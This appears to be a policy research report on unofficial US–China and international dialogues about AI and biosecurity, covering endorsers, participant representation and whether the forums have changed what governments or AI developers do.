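AI Safety Asia, which helped run the New Delhi panel, and Pour Demain joined the endorsers after the first version. St Petersburg State University, which was the only Russian endorser, is missing from the longer list, and INHR gives no reason. The endorsers on that list come from six of the 13 countries in the dialogue.

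No frontier AI developer is on either list. INHR wants governments to involve AI companies in planning future rules, but it published that request without public support from any of these developers. Their employees may still have contributed, since the dialogue includes private-sector participants whom INHR does not name.

CNAS is absent for a different reason. Its experts helped draft the recommendations, but its policy is not to endorse such texts as an institution, so its absence does not suggest that it disagreed.

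The endorsements are also narrower than the phrase "13 countries" suggests. Working group members took part as individuals, and INHR warns that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The endorsements are strong evidence of what 15 organisations will publicly support, but weaker evidence of what all the participants agreed, because INHR published no vote or list of objections.

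### The NTI–CACDA statement

NTI and CACDA went further on DNA screening. They began with an exchange in 2024 and met again online on 14 and 15 January 2025 to discuss the oversight of dual-use research, DNA screening, safeguards for biological AI and the training of young specialists, according to NTI. In November 2025 they brought together American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations in Beijing.

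The outcome was NTI and CACDA's *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, published in February 2026. It calls on the international community to "pursue mandatory" screening of both DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws and practices. That last condition lets each government decide matters such as which sequences to check and how to punish suppliers that ignore the rules. Even so, "mandatory" is a stronger word than INHR used, and both an American and a Chinese organisation endorsed it.

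The statement is less specific about AI. It calls for investment in technical guardrails and for joint international work on assessing new risks. It does not specify what the guardrails should do or who should install them, and it does not mention testing AI models or limiting their release. The evaluation group that NTI launched with Concordia AI six months later is an example of joint work on risk assessment.

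NTI and CACDA's most absolute position is that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Agreeing on this is easier than agreeing on AI models because nobody has built such an organism, so a ban would not take an existing product away from any company.

Only the two co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, signed the statement. NTI did not list the other participants or say which companies the industry experts came from. NTI and CACDA plan to continue the dialogue.

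### Red lines from AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve computer scientists more than biologists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award for computing, started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. There have been five meetings, and the texts from at least three of them deal with weapons of mass destruction or biological misuse.

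In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, Silicon UK reported. This is one of the few texts from these dialogues to cover both treaties, but it gives no test for "substantially", so evaluators could disagree about whether a model had crossed the line.

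The next day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) by FAR.AI, which ran the project that organised the meeting. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to anything, but few unofficial dialogues have publicly reported such direct access to Chinese officials and developers.

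The Venice statement of September 2024 added a way to enforce the red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, explains that developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems do not cross them. The burden of proof would fall on the company, and no country would have to open its developers to foreign inspectors.

The consensus statement from the London meeting of 17 to 19 April 2026 has a separate chapter on biological misuse. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute hosted the meeting, where participants drafted and signed the statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

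The signatories warned that in two years AI had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them at laboratory troubleshooting and similar tasks. They also wrote that, by mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The second claim is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, but it leaves out the trial's inconclusive main result.

The signatories recommended that companies that keep their models on their own servers verify users' identities and watch for misuse. They recommended that developers of open-weight models study and introduce ways to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They accepted that filtering is not a lasting solution by itself, but thought it could slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop something better. The London proposal is consistent with the doubts about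 filtering that Carter and colleagues reported, because those doubts concerned biological design tools and the proposal is about the most capable open-weight models.

Like NTI and CACDA, the London signatories wanted mandatory DNA screening. They also wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to measure how much a model helps experts and beginners. Authorities would get early access to the riskiest models under a tiered system like the one for safety in biological laboratories, so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone.

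The statement treats cyberattacks as the more urgent problem and makes stronger demands about them. For models with dangerous hacking abilities, the signatories wanted a legal agreement that would require tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They did not ask for such an agreement for biology. This difference probably reflects how soon they expected each kind of attack, since an open-weight model is just as hard to recall when the danger is biological.

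### Dialogues that mention biology in passing

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the talks took place in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, the talks concentrated on autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI until 2024, and progress was slow and uneven because relations between the two countries were worsening.

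After 14 rounds, the two sides have published shared work on terminology but apparently no joint text on biological weapons. The evidence that they agree about the danger comes from individual participants. Tsinghua's Xiao Qian wrote that small groups or individuals might gain abilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, and argued that neither country benefits from such a future (essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part for Brookings, also described a shared concern about terrorists and biology in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust.

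Differences in terminology can hinder these talks. In October 2025, participants in a separate dialogue on the digital economy noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", while Americans who speak of AI security are often thinking of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) therefore recommends official talks on making the two countries' test methods compatible, a goal the participants considered more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.

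The same agreement lists biotechnology, health care and green technology among the areas that suit joint AI research because they are not sensitive for national security. INHR and NTI, however, treat AI in biology as a potential danger that needs safeguards. Even harmless joint work on a medicine could involve data or tools that participants in another dialogue would want to restrict, so officials who received both sets of advice would have to decide which joint work in biology needs safeguards.

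### What "in a personal capacity" means

Because all participants speak in a personal capacity, their governments can disown whatever they discuss. Edelman called this "total deniability". A government risks very little by letting such talks go ahead, but an agreement reached in them binds no one.

People from different political systems use this freedom differently. The American side in Thailand included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre. His team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. Another American participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can also brief old colleagues informally "over a beer", and hoped the Chinese did the same. Ideas can reach government through these contacts, but officials can ignore them, and a former official may have fewer contacts after a change of administration.

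Many Chinese participants work for state universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they probably have less room to contradict official policy in public than a retired American general does. An endorsement from a centre at Tianjin University is therefore modest evidence that the authorities do not object to a text, but not that they will act on it. It can also be unclear who is an official. One American described a Chinese speaker at an earlier session as "a Chinese official", but may have used the word loosely.

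The same American assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence, and did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels might reach the Chinese government faster. But participants who expect this have good reason not to mention weaknesses in a model or in national defences, even under a confidentiality rule.

Official backing still matters. The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), although US officials had announced plans for a line to discuss incidents. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the two sides had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. Kyle Chan of Brookings said such a dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from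 the top in China".

The choice of subject also reflects these political limits. The NTI–CACDA statement, the London declaration and the accounts from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks concentrate on terrorists and other non-state actors, whom experts from both countries can condemn without accusing either government. None of them covers how a state might use AI in its own weapons programme, which is part of the gap that Hersman and Nelson identified. Edelman doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss even the terrorist threat, because the subject is so sensitive.

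## Who was in the room, and were China and the Global South included?

Chinese experts appear on all four lists of names that NTI and INHR have published for these forums, but most of them come from three institutions. People from the Global South make up a good share of the AIxBio Global Forum's named members, but none are on the list for the 2025 Munich exercise. The four lists include only two employees of frontier AI developers, one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

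### Counting the names

The table counts people by the institution beside their name, so a Nigerian scientist at an American university would count as American. The Global South column leaves out Singapore, a rich country. Including it would add one person to the count for the Forum and one to the count for the July 2025 statement. Concordia AI counts as Chinese, although INHR lists it under both China and Singapore. AI Safety Asia, in Hong Kong, does not count as Chinese. Government participants are people who work for a ministry, a public agency or the armed forces. Former officials and the staff of state universities and academies are not counted as government participants.

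The lists rarely give countries. The table places the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium and the Tech Governance Project in Nigeria, and the consultancy ArgIQ in Argentina.

| Forum | Total named | Chinese institutions | Global South | Frontier AI developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum, public member list | 19 of more than 25 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2025 statement, at launch | 40 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
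| July 2025 statement, later list | 43 | 4 | At least 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Munich exercise, 2025 | 14, plus two co-chairs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris workshop, 2025 | 2 of about 25 | Unknown | Probably none | Unknown | Some, number unknown |
| INHR endorsers | 15 organisations | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabat conference, 2024 | No attendee list; 190 to 200 people | At least 1 | Many, number unknown | At least 1 | Delegates from 46 states |

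The rows overlap, so their sum would count some people more than once. Thirteen of the Forum's 19 named members also signed the statement. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, also a named member, did not sign it, and the only signatory from a frontier developer is Anjali Gopal of Anthropic.

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) introduces its 40 names with "signatories include", so the launch list may have been incomplete. The web version, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, adds Sigrid Bratlie of Langsikt, Santanu Dasgupta of 4NBIO and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It does not say where 4NBIO is based, so the Global South figure in that row is a minimum.

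The Forum's public list includes only members who, in NTI's words, "wished to highlight their participation", and omits at least seven others. Think tanks usually gain from publicity, but company employees and serving officials may need permission to appear, so the list probably underrepresents them. Anthropic, for example, sent someone to the Forum's first meeting in April 2024 but has nobody on the list. It is even harder to tell who attended the working groups. Teran reported that some of the experts at the autumn 2024 sessions came from "major AI companies" but didn't name the companies.

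NTI named only the co-chairs of the Paris workshop, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sella Nevo of RAND. It described the other participants as policymakers and experts from AI safety institutes, AI developers and the biosecurity community. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues wrote that participants came from "advanced industrial economies", which excludes nearly all of the Global South and leaves it unclear whether China was included.

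The Rabat meeting was much larger and more official than the others. The OPCW reported that the 46 states came from all of its regional groups. Morocco's state news agency, MAP, counted more than 150 foreign participants, which suggests that up to a quarter of attendees were from Morocco.

Only three serving officials appear by name on the four lists: Nicole Wheeler of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Judith Okolo of Nigeria's biotechnology agency, and Colonel Roman Woelfel of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. None is a diplomat, although several of these forums aim to influence treaty negotiations.

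### The same Chinese institutions

With the later version of the statement, the four lists contain 12 Chinese entries. Concordia AI has four, Tianjin University three and Tsinghua University two. The other three are the Horizon Insights Center, Yi Zeng, and a plant-science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, accounts for three of its four entries and also spoke at two of the side events and briefings for BWC delegates.

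The field is small, and Western institutions also recur. Twist Bioscience, CEPI, IBBIS and Sentinel Bio each appear on three of the four lists. But the United States and Europe have many other names on those lists, so losing one institution would make little difference to their representation. Without Concordia AI, the Munich exercise would have had one Chinese participant and the Forum one named Chinese member.

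People who attend for several years learn which subjects are sensitive and can resume an argument where it stopped. Concordia AI also brings experience of testing models and working with a Chinese developer. But when the same few people keep attending, their support can be mistaken for broad Chinese support. Three texts endorsed by Tianjin University's biosafety centre or its director, for example, show only that one group has held a consistent view.

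Neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association appears on any of the four lists, though people from either could be among the unnamed members of the Forum or the evaluation group.

No employee of a Chinese frontier-model developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI, appears either. The nearest exception in any of these forums is Chemical.AI, a Chinese chemistry-software company that took part in the OPCW's work. The unnamed industry experts at NTI's November 2025 meeting in Beijing may have included someone from a leading Chinese developer, but there is no public evidence of it.

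The absence of developers matters because only they can remove dangerous data before training or delay the release of a model's weights.

Chinese officials are also absent from the four lists. They have taken part openly only in events held by organisations China belongs to, such as the OPCW's Shanghai workshop. According to DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety* (2025), participants there considered how to keep monitoring from missing technical advances. Unofficial forums may appeal less to a government that prefers to deal with these subjects in bodies where it has a vote.

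### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

The same four lists include 16 entries from the Global South. Seven are from Nigeria, five from India, two from Argentina, and one each from Jordan and Guinea. None are from Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan or Indonesia.

| Region | People on the lists | Organisations that endorsed INHR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ayodotun Bobadoye, Judith Okolo, Oyewale Tomori and Zakariyau Yusuf, all of Nigeria | CECIDE (Guinea and Switzerland) |
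| South Asia | Suryesh Namdeo, Ravi Panwar and Lakshmy Ramakrishnan, all of India | United Service Institution of India |
| Latin America | Maria Espona (Argentina) | None |
| Middle East | Lobna Ben Khelifa (Jordan) | None |

Only nine visible members of these unofficial forums are therefore from the Global South, and only one of them, Espona, is from Latin America. Several have substantial expertise. Tomori, for instance, works at a Nigerian centre for the genomics of infectious diseases. But it would be wrong to treat so few people as speaking for their regions, and none of them claims to.

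Attendance is also weak evidence of who chose the subject. NTI drafted the Forum's structure and research agenda before asking experts to comment, and its Munich and Paris partners were German and American organisations. Bobadoye helped present the July 2025 statement to BWC delegates in Geneva, giving a Nigerian organisation a visible role, but no public record shows who proposed the wording.

Even events in Asia can have a mostly Western line-up. AISA advertised six speakers for the New Delhi panel on AI safety and biosecurity in Asia, and only two came from Asian institutions. One of them, Panwar, is also a Forum member.

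Before that summit, Butchello complained that the convergence of AI and biology still wasn't getting the attention it needed. India's priorities were access and economic benefit. An Indian official could reasonably reply that India, as host, had set the agenda and a Washington organisation wanted a different one.

Morocco had more control over the Rabat conference, which its foreign minister co-chaired with the head of the OPCW. The Moroccan Foreign Ministry's *Morocco Hosts Global Conference on AI and Chemical Weapons Disarmament* lists four objectives for the country, beginning with deeper discussion of multilateral disarmament. In the final press release, the OPCW said it would make any AI technology it develops available to all member states, in line with its mandate. Neither the Munich exercise nor the Paris workshop produced anything comparable.

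The organisers of OPCW's *Global Conference on AI and the CWC* also seem to have considered who would get to speak. In a draft programme, they set aside 30 minutes of a 90-minute session on ethics and regulation for questions from the floor and asked the moderator to ensure balanced participation.

The NTS Centre in Singapore set its own agenda. At its BWC side event, it described how Southeast Asian countries perceive biological risks. It also identified ways for ASEAN, the region's association of states, to help its members report to the convention. Other regional centres could use the same approach for AI.

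Chinese institutions have had more influence over content than those in most other countries outside the West. INHR recommends the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, to governments as a useful precedent. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, convenes the evaluation group with NTI and so helped decide what the group would study. However, NTI seems to control admission, since its staff assess whether each applicant is suitable.

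### The case for wider inclusion

An engineered disease would spread to countries that had no part in making it, and the poorest would have the least protection. In the model behind the Munich exercise, Severance and colleagues assumed 21.5 ventilators per 100,000 people in the Americas, 3.1 in Africa and 2.4 in the World Health Organization's South-East Asian region, which includes India. In a scenario where a tenth of patients die without a ventilator, many more patients would die in the regions with fewer ventilators. Yet nobody on the participant list worked for an institution in Africa or South Asia.

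A country's stake in the outcome does not by itself show that its attendance would improve that outcome. Most of the safeguards belong to companies in the United States and China, and a stronger filter on an American model protects people in Lagos whether or not a Nigerian expert helped design it. For those safeguards, the absence of Chinese developers is a more serious gap than the absence of the missing countries.

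The argument is stronger for measures that many governments have to adopt themselves. An attacker can order DNA from whichever country has the weakest checks, so a screening rule confined to rich countries would be easy to evade. Most developing countries have barely begun to make policy on AI and biosecurity. Before the Paris summit, NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* found that only 27 per cent of 141 countries, or about 38, had a national AI strategy. None of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. The African Union's draft policy and ASEAN's guide to AI governance left it out too.

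Some of those governments have probably published strategies since. Their low starting point could mean that they have little to contribute to a technical discussion yet, but it could also be a reason to include them, since their officials may adopt rules sooner if they have followed the reasoning from the start. NTI took the second view in its white paper. It wanted solutions that reduce risk and that countries in very different circumstances are likely to adopt, and it expected AI development to spread beyond the few states that lead it now.

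China is a separate case because it already builds models that people everywhere can download. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Jack Goldsmith argued that the race between the two countries has left the danger from open models largely neglected, and that both have an interest in dealing with it. User checks by companies in one country do nothing about an open model from the other running on someone's own computer. The American public may be more open to cooperation than the state of relations suggests. In a YouGov poll that NTI and ReThink Media commissioned, nearly 80 per cent of registered voters thought working with China on catastrophic threats, including bioterrorism, was in the national security interest.

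Managed access provides the most concrete reason to include scientists from poorer countries, because its rules determine who can use a tool, and a requirement that seems trivial in Boston may exclude someone elsewhere. For example, users of GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, are asked to register with an institutional email address, which is easy for a university employee but harder for someone at a small clinic or community laboratory without its own email system. The Munich participants warned that very restrictive measures could widen global disparities in science and pandemic preparedness. None of them came from a Global South institution. Outsiders can notice the general problem, as they did, but are less likely to know which documents a laboratory in Kano or Dhaka can produce.

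Carter and Butchello reply that managed access can widen use as well as restrict it. Scientists who use a hosted tool face lighter checks than those who download it, and they don't have to run it on their own computers. Google DeepMind does roughly this with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version on its servers, but the weights are available only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Carter and Butchello also want funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who follow suitable access rules.

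This is a good answer to the shortage of computing power, but scientists still depend on the host, which could change its terms or have to block users in a country under sanctions. Scientists who expect that may prefer a weaker tool they can keep.

### The case for small groups

Small meetings are faster, and a forum that tried to represent every country could be as slow as the treaty bodies it was meant to supplement. The white paper noted this tension between regional representation and agility. Broad membership can also weaken a text, which may be why the July 2025 statement, with signatories from at least a dozen countries, is vague.

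A small meeting can still include many countries. The 14 people at the Munich exercise could have come from 14 countries without making the discussion any longer. Having many countries present did not prevent agreement at the Trieste exercise, where people from 32 countries accepted a joint report after two days. They did not have to agree on recommendations, which made it easier, but neither did participants in most of the meetings in the table.

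Candour is a better reason to limit numbers. An evaluator is more likely to admit to a few colleagues than to 200 delegates that a test has become useless. This kind of trust also takes time to build, which partly explains why organisers keep inviting the same people. That is a reason to keep the membership stable once they have chosen it, but not to exclude a particular country from the start.

Organisers also point to sensitive information, such as a method for getting past a safeguard, which is less likely to leak if fewer people hear it. This would justify a very small group for some discussions, probably limited to people the participating governments have vetted.

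NTI draws the evaluation group from only four jurisdictions because much of the evaluation work takes place there. The need to protect sensitive information does not justify this limit, since the group discusses only public information that an Indian or Brazilian evaluator could read anyway. The limit is reasonable for a group comparing existing tests. It would become less reasonable if the group's reporting template became an international standard, because evaluators elsewhere would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

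The Forum tries to combine the two approaches by having small working groups prepare material for the full membership. Under the white paper, places in these groups go to people with the interest and ability to contribute. This saves time, but it gives the most influence to those who write the first draft. Publishing the countries and sectors of each group's members, without their names, would let outsiders check whether the Global South takes part at that stage, while protecting individuals nearly as well as the present rules do.

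Who takes part should depend on the decision. Specialists from four jurisdictions can compare test methods among themselves, but setting rules about who counts as a legitimate scientist requires people from the countries whose scientists will be applying.

### What the participants themselves have asked for

CEPI is designing an AI platform to speed up vaccine development, with stricter checks for its riskier functions. It discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026, hosted with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that participants wanted decisions about which users and institutions to trust to depend on local context. They also wanted the bodies overseeing those decisions to be representative, transparent and trusted.

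Carter, a consultant, also co-wrote NTI's access framework, so the message has at least reached someone who designs such systems. CEPI says it is already developing its approach to governance, but it has not said how many seats African scientists or health officials would have. It also has to reconcile local judgement with its aim of setting clear, objective criteria in advance. It could do this by fixing what an applicant must prove and letting regional reviewers decide which evidence is good enough.

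In New Delhi, speakers focused more on practical capacity. According to Digital Watch's account of the public session on scientific AI, one speaker wanted small language models that can run on local devices in places with few resources, and wanted a system's intended users involved from the start. The same speaker described plans for a Global South network on trustworthy AI and a shared collection of safety resources within one or two years. Another called for investment in India's own ability to test models, including at the AI safety institute at IIT Madras, an engineering university.

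The New Delhi speakers put more emphasis on what their own institutions could do than NTI's essay on the Global South did. The essay urged developing countries to join global dialogues and press for strong rules in the countries where AI models are built. Both approaches would be useful, but a country with three specialists may have to choose between sending one to Geneva and having that person train biosafety officers at home. Unlike the New Delhi speakers, the younger leaders who met in Munich in February 2025 asked for a regular place in the discussion.

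Chinese officials at the OPCW have emphasised its technical role and help for developing countries, while Chinese experts in unofficial dialogues have called for tighter restrictions, such as mandatory DNA screening.

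## Have these forums changed what governments or AI developers do?

There is no firm evidence so far that these forums have changed how a frontier developer or a government handles AI and biology. It is fair to judge them by this because one of the AIxBio Global Forum's three main objectives, according to NTI, is to promote the adoption of national and global rules. The forums have produced some usable proposals and at least one working institution, and managed access has come closest to changing what developers or governments do.

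### A test with four steps

A forum can claim to have changed something only if a proposal gets through four steps:

1. A meeting took place.
2. It produced a text.
3. Someone with power over a model, a laboratory, a budget or a law took up the text.
4. They then did something they would not have done otherwise.

The last step, a change in what governments or AI developers do, is the hardest to show because it requires knowing what would have happened without the forum. A text cannot have influenced a policy that came before it. A credit in an official document is some evidence of influence, but people also cite texts out of politeness and borrow ideas without saying so. The best evidence is a traceable link between the proposal and the policy, such as a person who worked on both.

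Suppose a forum recommends in January that developers verify their users, and a company begins doing so in March. The forum may have influenced the company, but it probably made little difference if the company had been planning the checks since the previous summer because its own tests had alarmed it.

| Proposal | Text | Uptake by someone with power | Likelier rival cause | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
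| Managed access to biological design tools | NTI framework, January 2026 | Partial: CEPI is designing a similar system | Companies' existing practice and their own safety tests | Possible at CEPI, not established elsewhere |
| Shared reporting of evaluations | None yet from the NTI–Concordia AI group | Too early to judge | STREAM and the guidance from NAAIMES | Too early to judge |
| Cooperation among safety institutes on biology | Accounts of the 2025 Paris workshop | Not established | The institutes' official network and their direct work with companies | Not established |
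| Design histories sent with DNA orders | Draft data format, 2025 | Not established | Google DeepMind's work on watermarks | Not established |

"Not established" means that an effect is possible but the evidence does not show one.

### Managed access

Tiered access predates Carter and Butchello's project, which began with interviews of six developers and funders who had already used or considered managed access. EvolutionaryScale, for example, offered its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly released only a smaller version for academic research. Companies also restrict access to protect valuable data and products, so a developer that offers tiers today may simply be following normal commercial practice.

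OpenAI also seems to have developed its controls internally. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions access to less restricted models after the company considers their biosafety, security and intended use. OpenAI links the programme to its biosafety work and to the safety report on ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. The programme therefore probably began before NTI published its framework.

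OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to the company's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and government partners. It named four of the organisations OpenAI had worked with on biosecurity: the US and UK government bodies that test AI, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Frontier Model Forum. It did not mention NTI or the AIxBio Global Forum. GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model, whereas NTI wrote its framework for models trained on biological data.

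Companies' own tests explain when they added safeguards better than the forums do. ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology under its own safety framework, so the company switched on stronger safeguards. Anthropic also put a strict biology filter on Claude Fable 5 after its own assessment. People from Anthropic attended the AIxBio Global Forum's first meeting and may have learned something useful there, but the company had enough reason to act without it. Hersman and Nelson suggest that the risk of legal liability, along with genuine concern, also encouraged companies to make their safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

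Governments can quickly restrict access to AI models when they want to. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of trusted partners at the Trump administration's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). The reason was a cybersecurity review, so the case isn't evidence about biology. But it suggests that a forum could achieve more by persuading the few officials who make such requests than by publishing another general appeal to industry.

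CEPI's planned vaccine platform, which will also have tiered access, is the most likely example of the forums' influence. Sarah Carter co-wrote both NTI's framework and CEPI's account of its plans, so the framework's ideas could easily have reached CEPI through her. However, Carter and Olsen connect CEPI's approach to work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and to a 2024 statement by scientists who use AI for biological design. Carter might have given CEPI the same advice even if the Forum had never met.

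Microsoft's work with IBBIS, the organisation that NTI launched at Munich in 2024, is another promising case. Carter and Butchello report that the two worked together on tiered access to data and tools from a study in *Science*, which tested whether AI could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to get past DNA screening. Microsoft could have withheld the sensitive material completely, so the arrangement may have allowed more legitimate scientists to use it. This collaboration between a large developer and an institution NTI created is a more concrete result than a signature on a statement.

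NTI seems to think the framework still needs wider adoption. When it released the framework, it asked funders and governments to create incentives for others to use it.

### Evaluations, safety institutes and DNA orders

The NTI–Concordia AI group on evaluations began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge it by its lack of results. If Western evaluators start to report their tests in more detail, STREAM or NAAIMES will be at least as likely a cause as the group, since both published guidance before it existed. A change among Chinese developers would be easier to credit to the group, because China does not belong to NAAIMES.

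The Paris workshop's influence is also hard to establish. Its participants wanted safety institutes to cooperate more on biology, but the institutes had formed their network three months earlier. OpenAI credits the American and British institutes with helping its biosecurity work, but that help could easily have developed through direct contact with the company.

A workshop may also persuade an institute that lacks the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help govern the most advanced AI and finds that none clearly controls testing or release decisions. A June 2026 executive order began to create a classified testing process, but the process is voluntary and focuses on cyberattacks. Responsibility in China is also divided among many agencies.

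American officials had heard warnings about AI and biological weapons before the Forum existed. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a government building beside the White House and told officials that a chatbot had helped him identify the ingredients for a pandemic. Hersman and Nelson think the demonstration made a powerful impression. Experts can give private briefings like this without a forum, but each briefing reaches only one government.

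As an alternative to NTI's proposal to send a design's history along with a DNA order, Google DeepMind is looking at whether it can adapt SynthID, its system for watermarking AI-generated images and text, to biological sequences. AI News describes this work as exploratory. Both ideas are meant to address the same weakness in DNA screening. NTI and Google DeepMind may have influenced each other, since a DeepMind employee is a member of the Forum, but they could also have reached similar answers separately.

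### When unofficial talks influence policy

Research on Track II diplomacy offers only limited help with these cases. Kaye's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* noted that the literature came mostly from conflict resolution. Formal evaluations are rare because nobody can assign some countries to hold a dialogue and others to go without. Organisers also tend to start talks when relations are already changing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the talks from other causes.

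Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* sets out several ways such talks could help, for example by working on technical problems that officials have no time for. Almost all of these depend on ideas reaching people in government, so Founders Pledge advises donors not to support dialogues with no connection to policymaking. It also warns that governments may use the talks to gather intelligence or spread false information. Founders Pledge is a charity that supports such work, and its paper offers theories without measuring results.

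Some evidence that these forums influence governments comes from AI. According to Tech Policy Press, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. If so, it reached policymakers and may have changed what they did, though the two governments did not continue the official talks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the dialogue's glossary of AI terms its most tangible output. The glossary helps officials know when they are talking about the same thing, but it does not bring the two countries' policies closer.

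The Pugwash Conferences are the best-known case in arms control. They began in 1957, when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons together. In the 1960s, American participants argued against anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They said a country facing such a defence would build more warheads to overwhelm it. They also feared that the defence would make striking first more tempting, because after a first strike it would have to stop only the few missiles the other side had left.

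The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings with the Americans. Several Soviet participants had personal or institutional links to the country's leaders. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which at first limited each side to two defended sites. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that the scientists significantly influenced the Soviet decision.

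Even so, it is uncertain whether Pugwash passes the last step of the test. Soviet leaders wanted an arms-control agreement to improve relations, and they may already have concluded that missile defence would not work. American officials also made the case against it to them directly. Very little evidence survives of the advice they received. Chen (2019) modelled Pugwash contacts and nuclear treaties as two connected networks and found that each reinforced the other, so better relations between governments probably caused some of the contact between scientists.

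Pugwash also shows a weakness in the test. The American scientists succeeded mainly by changing the minds of well-connected colleagues, which did not require a published text. A forum on AI and biology could have the same kind of effect and leave little record.

### How far the comparison holds for companies

In 1972 two governments controlled the missiles and could agree to limit them. With AI, a scientist who returns from a meeting may have to persuade only one company. But the Soviet scientists' influence depended on their access to leaders. Few employees of AI developers appear on the forums' public lists, so there is little evidence of comparable access to the people who decide when to release a model.

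A treaty also assures each side that the other will accept the same limit. A company that restricts a model on its own may lose customers to a competitor that does not. It would also be giving up a product that works, while Soviet leaders may have been giving up a weapon they no longer thought was effective.

Participants in these forums also have more other ways to communicate than Pugwash participants did. American developers can speak directly to government testers and to one another through the Frontier Model Forum, so they would probably learn much of what they hear at an unofficial meeting anyway. Talks between Americans and Chinese resemble Pugwash much more closely, because the two sides have fewer other ways to discuss these subjects. Many of the Chinese participants also work for state institutions, as the Soviet scientists did, and may have contacts that foreigners know nothing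 about.

### Criticisms of the forums

Critics can fairly say that many of the texts are too general to act on. The Forum's July 2025 statement, for example, contains no specific request to anyone in particular. It was still useful as a reference for Hong and colleagues, who cited it in the report of their laboratory trial as an example of the concerns that made the trial worth running. This is a modest influence on research, and it risks circular reasoning. The statement cites no studies, so later authors can use it to show that experts are worried but not that the worry is justified.

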